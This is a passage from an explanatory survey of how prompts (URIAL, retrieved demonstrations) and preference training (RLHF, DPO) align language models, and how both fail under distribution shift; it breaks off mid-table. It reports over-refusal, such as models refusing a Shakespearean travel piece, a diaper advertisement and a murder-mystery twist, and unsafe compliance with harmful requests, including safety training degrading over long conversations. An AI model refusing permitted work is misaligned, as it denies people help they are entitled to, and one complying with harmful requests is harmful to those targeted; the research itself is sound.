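# Prompt-based alignment of language models under distribution shift and in safety edge cases

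## What are preference-based and prompt-based alignment, and what counts as a distribution shift?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This produces a base model. Assistants such as ChatGPT have had further training so that they answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Alignment means shaping a model's behaviour towards what people want from it. Preference-based alignment does this with data on which of two responses is better, usually by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Prompt-based alignment, also called tuning-free alignment, leaves the weights alone and places instructions, example answers or both before the user's request. With either method, the developer works from a limited set of examples,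 and users then send requests that the developer did not anticipate when collecting those examples.

### One request, three set-ups

Suppose someone asks how to hurt a colleague who has taken credit for their work. A base model's response depends on the kind of document the question resembles. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) points out that the model may reply with more questions, because web pages often list related questions together without answering them. It may also repeat the question, add background, or give the advice.

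A preference-trained model will normally decline and perhaps suggest speaking to a manager, because its training has repeatedly favoured such replies over compliant ones. The third set-up uses the base model again, but adds about a page of text before the request. That text describes an honest and helpful assistant and includes a sample question, "What is the best way to torture a friend who stole my money?", followed by a reply in which the assistant sympathises, declines and refers the user to the authorities. This makes a similar reply to the new request a likely continuation.

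Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared these set-ups on 200 harmful requests, with ChatGPT grading the safety of each answer from 1 to 5. The base model Llama-2-7B, with only a template to mark where the question ends and the answer begins, averaged 1.57. The version that Meta had trained on human preferences averaged 5.00. With the prompt just described, which Lin and colleagues call URIAL, the base model reached 4.29. They also tried a prompt made of examples similar to each request, which a search program picked from a store of 800,000, and that brought the base model only to 2.17. A prompt could therefore do much of the work of training on this test, but only if it was the right prompt. (URIAL also contained written instructions, so the choice of examples cannot explain the whole difference.)

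Base models also refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful instructions, while their chat versions refused 90%. Commenters doubted that recent base models are "pure", since developers now filter the training text and mix in model-written instructions and answers. This objection is fair for two of the three models. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the instructions, though often in short, blunt statements.

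The content of the training text matters. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), an ordinary base model completed 44% of unsafe prompts, compared with 11% for one whose developers had built safety into pretraining. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that different opening words lead a base model towards refusing or complying, and that these behaviours correspond to different types of training document. Their causal test concerned mathematics rather than safety. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout one stage of the training data and retrained the model. When they forced answers to open with "Chicken", accuracy on a set of problems was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% without the edit. An opening word works as a cue because of the text it appeared with in training, and an aligning prompt plausibly relies on similar associations.

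### Preference data and training

A unit of preference data consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. For the request about the colleague, the preferred response might be a polite refusal with a suggestion, and the dispreferred one a list of ways to do harm. The labels are relative, which causes problems in practice. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had a language model check two widely used datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "preferred" meant only the safer of the two responses, and 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, the dispreferred response was often just the less helpful one, and 87.2% of the dispreferred responses were safe. Training on such pairs without filtering them can teach a model something quite different from safe behavior.

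In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the pairs to train a separate reward model to score the preferred response higher than the dispreferred one. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model discourages the language model from getting high scores with strange answers.

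Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the stored pairs without a reward model. It adjusts the weights to make the preferred response more probable relative to the dispreferred one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO is simpler and more stable than RLHF, but in its usual form it learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas in RLHF the model keeps producing new ones for the reward model to judge. Before either method, developers commonly use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers without any comparison.

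### Three forms of prompt-based alignment

Written instructions are the simplest form of prompt-based alignment. A system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation, specifies the model's role and what it should avoid. Even a short description can have a large effect. In a check reported in the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when given two sentences describing a chat with a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, although those sentences did not mention harm. Many of these refusals were what the post calls "incompetent": the model said it did not understand or could not help, which counts as a refusal but shows little judgement about the request.

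A fixed set of demonstrations adds the same example requests and model answers to every prompt. It relies on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt. URIAL normally uses three demonstrations along with written instructions. Since the text never changes, a computer can process it once and reuse the result. But coverage, meaning how closely the examples resemble the requests that will arrive, is limited because three examples can represent only a narrow range of requests.

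Retrieved demonstrations are an attempt to solve that problem. The developer keeps a store of demonstrations, and a search program picks the ones most similar to each new request. Han built a store of 9,716 requests with answers from ChatGPT's underlying model. The search program represented each request as a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and placed an average of 9.4 demonstrations in the prompt, with the closest match last. Han then compared a 13-billion-parameter base model's answers to 300 general requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The base model won 11.4% of comparisons without demonstrations, 62.9% with demonstrations drawn at random from the store, and 78.4% with retrieved ones. Most of the gain in helpfulness came from having demonstrations at all, and a smaller part came from their relevance.

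Preference data can be stored this way as well as used for training. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) does both with the same kind of triples. In the retrieval version, the program looks up the preferred responses closest to the request and, separately, the closest dispreferred ones. It then places both groups in the prompt with an instruction to follow the first and avoid the second. Retrieval therefore depends on finding suitable examples when a request arrives, whereas training has already spread the examples' influence through the weights.

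### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the requests used to build or test a system and those it later receives. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied natural shifts, which arise unintentionally. They divided real requests to OpenAI models by month, user group and place, then fine-tuned smaller models on one part and tested them on another. They measured the similarity between sets of requests with MAUVE, a score on which a value near 1 means the sets are very similar. Random samples scored 0.96 against each other, compared with 0.61 for different user groups, 0.54 for different periods and 0.05 for different places.

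They also compared each model with one trained on requests from the same user group or period as the test. The mismatched model lost 87% of these comparisons across user groups but only 44% across periods, even though the user groups looked slightly more alike than the periods did. Some of this gap comes from the study design, since the better-matched model in the time tests had also trained on the earlier months. Still, the measured size of a shift appears to be a poor guide to how much it hurts performance.

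Shifts differ in kind as well as in size. The simplest kind is a change of topic, as when a developer trains a model to refuse requests about cybercrime and users ask about physical violence. Language and format can also change while the purpose stays the same. Among the requests that Seegmiller and Preum collected, an early one asks for sentences containing the word "impartial", and a later one gives a long list of formatting rules for writing image descriptions. Another request, from Paris, is in French, even though the researchers had meant to keep only English.

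Conversation length matters because many safety examples are a single question and answer. In an August 2025 blog post quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The company's example was a model that correctly gives a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for cases where risk emerges over time and may not be evident in any single message.

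The task itself can change from answering questions to taking actions. Models now use tools that read files, run programs and alter settings, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Halloran contrasts a question about building a bomb, which models have learned to refuse, with a request to add a login key to a settings file. The second request contains no alarming words, but carrying it out may give an intruder access.

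Adversarial wording differs from all of these because someone chooses it to make the system fail. A user whose request is refused may rephrase it until a version succeeds, and some programs automate this process. Results averaged over ordinary users are weak evidence about this case, since the attacker needs only one wording that works.

### The generalisation gap

Researchers often express the effect of a shift as a generalisation gap: the score on the source domain, where the training examples come from, minus the score on the target domain, where the new requests come from. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used cybercrime as the source and violence as the target. Their safety score is the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. Before any alignment training, two base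 models gave these figures:

| Base model | Source score | Target score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.40 | 32.90 | 5.50 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 35.94 | 48.22 | −12.28 |

A gap is positive when the model does worse on the new subject and negative when it does better. Neither model had yet learned from the cybercrime examples, so these gaps reflect the two sets of questions and what each model learned in its initial training, not a failure to generalize from the examples. Interpreting a gap measured after alignment therefore requires comparing it with the base model's gap. It also requires the scores themselves, because a model that scores 40 on both subjects has a gap of zero but still gives a flagged response 60% of the time.

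### Two opposite failures

Unsafe compliance is when a model does something it should decline to do. Alignment training does not rule it out. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the publicly released, instruction-trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. A model's behaviour can also vary between samples. When Han gave base models retrieved demonstrations and asked for a brutal insult with swearing, the same model politely declined in one sample and wrote the insult in another.

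The opposite failure is over-refusal, declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a model, SafeLM, that refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the ground that the style was inappropriate. It also declined to design a diaper advertisement because the product was for children. Lin and colleagues found that a preference-trained Llama-2 model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

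Both failures are most likely in safety edge cases, where the wording is a poor guide to the right response. A question about how to kill a Python process sounds violent but is about stopping a computer program. The login key example is the reverse, a harmful request that sounds harmless. A refusal rate, the share of requests in a stated set that the model declines, therefore means little unless the reader knows what is in the set. For example, a useless model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a set of harmful ones.

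### From familiar prompts to unfamiliar ones

The rest of the subject concerns whether a good score on familiar prompts predicts behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Developers have to rely on such predictions because they can test only on prompts they already have. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that, during limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had missed. It added that test conditions will "never perfectly match" real ones.

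Results from Kumar and colleagues show how much a model's performance on familiar data can differ from its performance on other benchmarks. They took three models with their built-in safeguards removed and trained them with standard DPO. On held-out pairs from the same data, the Llama, Qwen and Yi models assigned the safe response a higher probability in 88.9%, 86.1% and 83.6% of cases, respectively. On three other safety benchmarks, they gave harmful responses to about 22%, 38% and 10% of requests on average. Yi therefore scored lowest on the familiar data but was the safest on the other benchmarks. Three models are too few to establish a pattern. Yi was also somewhat less harmful than the others before training, and choosing between two ready-made responses is easier than writing a safe one.

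## How can a prompt align a model, and how does it compare with training?

Prompting is one of several ways to align a model without changing its weights. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups these methods by whether they act before the model generates its answer, during generation, or afterwards by correcting the result. People use them mostly because fine-tuning is expensive, can damage knowledge the model already has, and may be impossible for outsiders if a company keeps the weights to itself. The prompting method URIAL acts before generation, and much of the later work on prompt-based alignment builds on it.

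### The URIAL prompt

URIAL stands for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". Its prompt opens with instructions that Lin and colleagues adapted from the system prompt of Llama-2-chat, Meta's tuned model. The instructions introduce a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with each request under the heading "Query" and each reply under "Answer". They also call for detailed, well-structured answers in an engaging tone, prohibit harmful or illegal content, and allow the assistant to decline controversial topics.

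Three demonstrations follow. In one, the user asks about torturing a friend who stole money. In another, a detective wants to get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and in the third, the user asks for some common types of renewable energy. Lin and colleagues restyled the answers to imitate ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, numbered points that each give a topic and some details, and a closing remark. In an ordinary instruction dataset, the answer to the energy question might be just a list of sources. They restyled the refusal in the same way, where a plainer example would only decline. The answer to the detective lists legal interrogation techniques and warns that intimidation and coercion are illegal, which places it between a refusal and ordinary help.

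The user's request goes at the end under one more "Query" heading, and the base model continues the document with text that is likely to come under "Answer". Everything before the request is 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. In a longer conversation, the developer adds the earlier exchanges as if they were further demonstrations.

### Where tuned and base models differ

URIAL grew out of a comparison between tuned models and their base models. Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable next token. At every position, they gave its base model the same request and the answer so far, then checked how the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. That token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

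The tokens outside the base model's top three were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Factual words were usually the base model's first choice too. In one answer these included "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the breed's size. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

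At each position, the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. After the words "Thank you for asking! The", a base model will probably go on to answer the question, though it might never have written those words unprompted. The two models could therefore show high agreement along the tuned model's path but still give very different answers when each starts from scratch.

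The average also gives every token the same weight. In a 200-token reply, a single "cannot" is half a percent of the tokens, but it may decide whether the user receives dangerous instructions. Grouping safety disclaimers with greetings as "stylistic" makes sense when studying knowledge, but it is misleading when studying safety, because the few tokens that differ may determine whether the reply is harmful.

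A model's ranking of possible next tokens can also stay the same while their probabilities change. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) compared full next-token probability distributions across 25 answers. Adding the URIAL prompt to a base model changed its predictions for the first few tokens but hardly changed them after that. Fine-tuning changed them throughout the answer, even with only three training examples. Training evidently changes predictions in a way that a prompt does not, although this measurement alone doesn't show whether the extra change is useful.

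Evidence from newer models also suggests that the opening of an answer matters. Wang and colleagues supplied the base model Olmo-3-7B with the first two tokens of its answer, a piece of punctuation with line breaks and then "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%, and this training had raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65. A different opening raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%. But the researchers found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and their trained models had not been through the several stages of training that a commercial assistant receives. On safety requests, changing only the punctuation and spacing around "Okay" could switch Olmo between careful refusal and ready compliance.

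Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels!*, built a method on the same observation. It keeps the demonstrations in the prompt while the model writes its first ten tokens, then deletes them. To preserve some of their influence, it copies over the model's internal state at the markers that separate the request from the answer. On Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, this worked better than leaving the demonstrations in place, came close to the tuned versions and was up to 5.45 times faster. If a prompt has most of its effect on the first few words of the response, prompting can take very little compute, but its success then depends heavily on getting those words right.

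### The 2023 results

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 requests taken from existing collections. For 800 ordinary requests, GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. The other 200 were the harmful requests behind the safety scores given earlier. The averages over all six qualities, including safety, were as follows:

| Base model | With URIAL | Tuned version |
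|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The best version of GPT-4 at the time scored 4.80. These models are now outdated, but the result was surprising in 2023 because a one-page prompt had matched or beaten the companies' own tuning on two of three models. Lin and colleagues suggested that tuning may matter less when the base model is strong.

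Safety makes up only a sixth of each average, so a model can raise its average a good deal through style. On Mistral-7B, URIAL's largest advantages were in depth (0.29) and engagement (0.27), and its prompt instructs the model to give detailed answers in an engaging tone. Style less obviously explains its 0.21 lead in factual accuracy. In one example, the tuned Mistral model answered that Facebook had not changed its corporate name, while the base model with URIAL gave the new name. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that fine-tuning can make a model lose knowledge.

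Human judges saw less of a difference. They compared 100 pairs of answers from the two Mistral models and called 71.1% ties, preferring URIAL's answer in 20.0% and the tuned model's in 8.9%. The safer reading of these results is that URIAL's answers were about as good as the tuned model's, not better.

Lin and colleagues also replaced all three demonstrations with different ones, and Mistral-7B averaged 4.64, compared with 4.63 for the original set. This suggests that the result did not depend on those particular demonstrations. However, they tested only one replacement set on one model, which doesn't show how much worse a careless choice would be. Going from three demonstrations to eight made Llama-2-7B safer but lowered its other scores. Lin and colleagues noted that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

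### Stronger base models, wider gaps

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on more models, with a test that Lin and colleagues had used for only 8% of their requests. MT-Bench contains 80 difficult questions on subjects such as coding, mathematics, writing and the humanities. Each has a follow-up question, and GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10. Zhao and colleagues tried nine base models, and with URIAL every one of them had a lower average than its tuned counterpart. Six are shown here, with URIAL's score first and the tuned model's second:

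| Base model | First answer | Second answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

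URIAL beat tuning on first answers for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both from the original study. For the stronger models that came later, tuning leads by a wide margin. Lin and colleagues expected the opposite from better base models. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned version's average rose by 1.54 points while URIAL's fell by 0.71. The gap widened both because tuning improved and because the newer base model responded less well to this particular prompt.

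One possible explanation from Zhao and colleagues is that the best demonstrations differ from model to model, and Lin and colleagues chose theirs using the older models. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this when they tested demonstrations that worked well on Mistral-7B on two other models and got mixed results. The gap between URIAL and tuning also varies by subject. Llama-3.1-8B with URIAL scored 9.00 on humanities questions, against 9.80 for the tuned version, but only 3.25 against 6.50 on mathematics.

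MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions and does not test whether it declines harmful requests. The URIAL prompt that Zhao and colleagues print also differs from the version described above. Its demonstrations cover renewable energy, an arithmetic problem and deep-frying a turkey, and neither they nor the instructions include a refusal. A low score here does not mean that a prompted model is unsafe. The score is only indirect evidence about safety, because it shows how well a prompt's influence extends to requests unlike its examples.

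### What the demonstrations contribute

Some of URIAL's apparent success comes from how its code chooses tokens. The code uses a repetition penalty and a temperature of 0, which means it always takes the most probable next token. At temperature 1, it would instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. With URIAL's settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any demonstrations, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

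The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, and URIAL's also dropped with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1. The tuned model did about equally well at every setting. Zhao and colleagues infer that fine-tuning changes the token probabilities so that even less likely tokens lead to decent answers. This fits their finding that fine-tuning changes predictions throughout an answer.

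They also separated the written instructions from the demonstrations. Leaving out the instructions made little difference, while each added demonstration tended to improve first answers. Next, they deliberately spoiled the demonstrations. These are the first-answer scores for Llama-3.1-8B, with URIAL's three demonstrations and with three more that a search had selected:

| Content of the demonstrations | Three | Six |
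|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Answers without questions | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Random answers from other categories | 3.73 | 4.36 |
| Correct answers | 6.95 | 7.81 |

With three demonstrations, the answers alone helped almost as much as complete question-and-answer pairs, which suggests that the prompt mainly shows the model what a good answer looks like. Mismatched pairs were usually worse than no demonstrations, and with six of them the score fell to 2.13 on a scale whose minimum is 1. A prompt can therefore lead a model to answer open-ended questions badly, whereas earlier research on classification found that wrong labels in the examples do little harm, because the examples mostly convey the format and the set of possible labels.

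Zhao and colleagues put up to 50 demonstrations in Mistral's prompt and up to 250 in Llama's, drawn at random from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers. First answers stopped improving somewhere between 10 and 30 demonstrations. Careful selection was more efficient. Trying 100 candidates as a fourth demonstration and keeping the best raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Adding a fifth and a sixth raised it to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27.

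The search chose demonstrations using MT-Bench questions, so some of this gain may be specific to that test. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on 805 other requests, adding the fourth demonstration raised the win rate from 7.28% to 8.61%. With three random SkillMix examples instead of URIAL's, the win rate was 11.56%. The choice of examples can therefore matter much more than Lin and colleagues' single replacement set suggested.

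The form of example answers also affects safety, both in training and in prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three versions of the same refusals. When each refusal opened with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", the model answered 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. It answered 60% when the phrase came at the end, and 71% when the refusals contained only the explanation. Compliance with one set of harmful requests stayed at 2% in all three cases, but on another set it rose from 2% to 6% without the phrase. Explanations without the stock phrase also reduced needless refusals when Kim and Kim used them as demonstrations in a prompt. Examples can therefore teach a model unintended habits, such as refusing harmless questions because they contain alarming words.

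### A follow-up question as a gap in coverage

The second answers in MT-Bench are a small, clear case of distribution shift, because each of URIAL's demonstrations has only one question and one answer, and nothing in the prompt shows how to handle a follow-up. Most of URIAL's shortfall against tuned models is on these second answers. For Llama-3-70B, URIAL was 1.25 points behind the tuned model on first answers and 3.42 behind on second answers. For GPT-4-Base, the differences were 1.00 and 3.99.

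Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each demonstration, then rerunning the test. Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score rose to 6.44, compared with 5.31 with the original URIAL prompt and 5.17 with no prompt. The new text might also have helped because it came from a stronger model or made the prompt longer, and first answers did improve by 0.36 points. But second answers improved by 1.13 points, about three times as much, and the most natural explanation for the difference is that the original demonstrations had no second turn.

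Demonstrations of the right kind helped both models, but did not give either one all the benefits of tuning. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the same change raised the second-answer score from 5.55 to 5.68, the base model's score with no prompt. Adding three two-turn demonstrations, with a label to separate them from the single-turn ones, raised it to 6.31, and doubling the number of extra demonstrations gave no further benefit. Llama's best result was 6.71, a full point below its tuned counterpart.

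The makers of those tuned models had trained them on far more data than any prompt can hold. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the same SkillMix examples both as demonstrations in a prompt and as data for fine-tuning. Mistral's first answers were almost equally good under the two methods with up to 50 examples, and better under fine-tuning with more. Llama-3.1-8B's first answers were better under prompting with between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best result.

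Adding more SkillMix examples improved the fine-tuned models' second answers but made the prompted models' second answers worse, until they fell below those of the plain base model. The examples were all single exchanges, so only fine-tuning carried over to a format missing from them.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prompted model imitates the style of its examples too closely. The layout of the prompt may add to this. In a document made of dozens of unrelated questions, each new "Query" heading starts a new subject, so a base model may treat a follow-up as unrelated to what came before. Consistent with this, when Zhao and colleagues put URIAL in front of a tuned Mistral model that could already handle follow-ups, its second-answer score dropped from 7.18 to 6.48, about twice the drop for first answers. The evidence comes from 80 questions and two fairly small base models, and it concerns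 following instructions. Still, the comparison is direct, and training generalised better with the same examples and under the same shift.

### Is alignment superficial?

The idea that alignment is superficial comes from LIMA, a 2023 project in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples and got a capable assistant. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its initial training, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Lin and colleagues saw their token comparison and URIAL's scores as strong support for this idea. If good behaviour is already present in the base model and only needs bringing out, a short prompt might bring it out everywhere, including on unfamiliar requests.

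*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) provides further evidence for this view. A base model's answers to an open question vary a lot, and the tuned model's single long answer tends to combine the useful parts of several of them. Tuning removed very little helpful content. When the researchers gave base models demonstrations and hints about what the answer should contain, the answers were as similar to a tuned model's as the tuned model's answers are to each other.

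This shows that a base model can produce such answers, but not that a prompt written in advance will get them, since writing the hints requires knowing roughly what a good answer to that request would include. With ordinary URIAL and no hints, Llama-2-7B scored 4.00 for helpfulness on a set of controversial questions, compared with 2.21 for the base model and 4.78 for the tuned one.

Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "superficial". Critics have pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more fine-tuning, which seems odd if the ability was there all along. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that could settle such arguments. They ask how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score on a task. Formally,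 the complexity of task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The researchers compress each of these and count the bits, so they can compare prompting and fine-tuning on one scale. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so every measurement is an upper limit on it.

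Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this to mathematics, translation and instruction following, using the recent base models SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. Without any additions, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest model to 72.2%. Prompts, including URIAL-style ones, generally worked best when the program had to be very short, but their gains were modest. Fine-tuning on examples did better at medium lengths, and the highest scores required programs that stored new weights.

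SmolLM3's results show how much the target score matters. Before further training, its mathematics score peaked at 58.4%, which took a program of about 6 gigabytes. After its developers' full training, it reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made almost no difference. That process included training data for this test, which may explain some of the improvement. So alignment looks superficial if the goal is a fair score, and much less so if the goal is a high one. Roughly the same thing happened to URIAL between 2023 and 2024, as tuned models raised the standard. The tasks did not include safety, where a fair score may not be enough.

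In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on six base models and their tuned versions. He then compared what the probes could detect with the models' answers. One test used true and false statements, some containing "not". The probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until they were tuned. In another test, the models had to say whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The probes again did well and the answers were again poor, but this time tuning made the answers worse on average.

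In both cases the information was already in the base model, as the hypothesis predicts, and tuning mainly changed how the model used it. But the changes involved early layers of the network in one test and middle layers in the other, so "superficial" is a poor description of where they happen.

Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at recognising AI writing in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it tended to mistake human chat messages for AI ones and AI chat messages for human ones. Correct examples from one kind of text can make a model worse on another, even when training only changes how the model uses what it already has.

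## What happens when the demonstration store holds nothing like the request?

URIAL's demonstrations contain no follow-up questions, and models prompted with URIAL handled follow-ups badly. A developer who notices such a gap can add an example, but a prompt has limited room and users will always ask for things it leaves out. Retrieving demonstrations from a large store makes more examples available than one prompt can hold, but the retrieved examples can be no more suitable than the best match in the store.

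### How the search works

The developer first runs every stored request through an embedding model, a neural network that turns texts into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a new request arrives, the search program embeds it the same way and ranks the stored examples by how similar their vectors are to the new one. It then copies the top k examples and their answers into the prompt, where k is a number the developer chooses.

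A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If q is the vector of the new request and x is the vector of a stored one, then

similarity(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. Some systems use the distance between the vectors instead. BM25, an older method, uses no vectors and scores examples by the words they share with the request, giving rare words more weight.

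Suppose a store contains questions about cooking and housework, and k is 3. One user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The three best matches are all about stains, with similarities of 0.85, 0.81 and 0.78. Another user asks how to read a flatmate's messages without her finding out. The best match is a question about sharing a recipe with a flatmate, with a similarity of 0.31, and the next two score 0.29 and 0.27.

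Both users' prompts get three examples. The program uses the scores only for ranking and leaves them out of the prompt, so nothing there marks the second set as a poor match. All three examples in that set show an assistant giving cheerful, practical help. A base model that continues this document may well give the same kind of help with the flatmate's messages.

Retrieval returns the three highest-scoring examples even when all the scores are low, so nothing signals a gap in the store unless the developer sets a minimum score. With a minimum of 0.6, the question about wine would keep its three examples and the question about messages would get none. The program could then use a fixed safety prompt or record the request for someone to review. Halloran's algorithm for RAG-Pref has no such minimum and always retrieves the top k preferred and top k dispreferred responses.

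A threshold of 0.6 may be strict with one embedding model and lax with another, because models differ in the scores they typically produce, so the developer has to tune it on requests the system has already received. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026), a study of an AI agent for EEG recordings of brain activity, recommends more generally that the system show which parts of its reference material were absent from the prompt. It argues that a confident answer based on incomplete retrieval is itself a failure.

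### What can be missing

In the example of the flatmate's messages, the store has no demonstrations on the topic, but this may not do much harm. In Han's experiment, randomly chosen demonstrations produced most of the gain in helpfulness, because even an example on an unrelated subject shows a base model how an assistant answers.

A store can also cover the topic but lack the right kind of answer. Suppose the developer adds several hundred questions about phones and messaging, all with helpful replies. The search now finds close matches for the question about the flatmate, and they pass the threshold, but they all show an assistant complying. The store needs examples in which the assistant refuses, warns the user or asks about their purpose, and adding more examples of ordinary help will not provide them.

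The nearest example can also be misleading when a small difference in wording changes the right answer. A store might include a helpful reply to someone who wants to add a new laptop's login key to a server. If another user asks to add a key that came in a stranger's email, the search will probably rank that example first. The opposite mistake can happen when a question about killing a Python process retrieves a stored refusal about killing an animal. A similarity threshold doesn't filter out these examples because their similarity to the request is high.

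Researchers in different fields have warned about this. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), which uses a small model to extract information from aviation safety reports, notes that a retrieved example may resemble a new report without covering the categories the new report needs. *What the LLM Should Not Say* adds that examples can anchor an answer to the wrong case, and that extra warnings in a prompt can increase over-refusal. These warnings describe possible effects, not measured rates.

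Better selection can help with part of the problem. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* that ranking by similarity alone often retrieves irrelevant or redundant examples. Their method estimates which topics a request involves and the model's knowledge of each. It then adds demonstrations one at a time, favouring those that cover needed topics where the model's knowledge is weak and that earlier picks have not covered. This makes better use of a store, but it cannot retrieve an example the store lacks. A method that tracks only topics may also treat a refusal and a helpful answer on the same subject as equally good coverage.

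### 800,000 general examples and three handwritten ones

Lin and colleagues' safety scores show how little the size of a store can matter. For their retrieval test they combined two public collections of instructions and answers, kept pairs with longer answers, and ended up with 800,000. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Set-up | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
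| Template only | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Fixed examples in a plain style | 3.32 | 1.97 |
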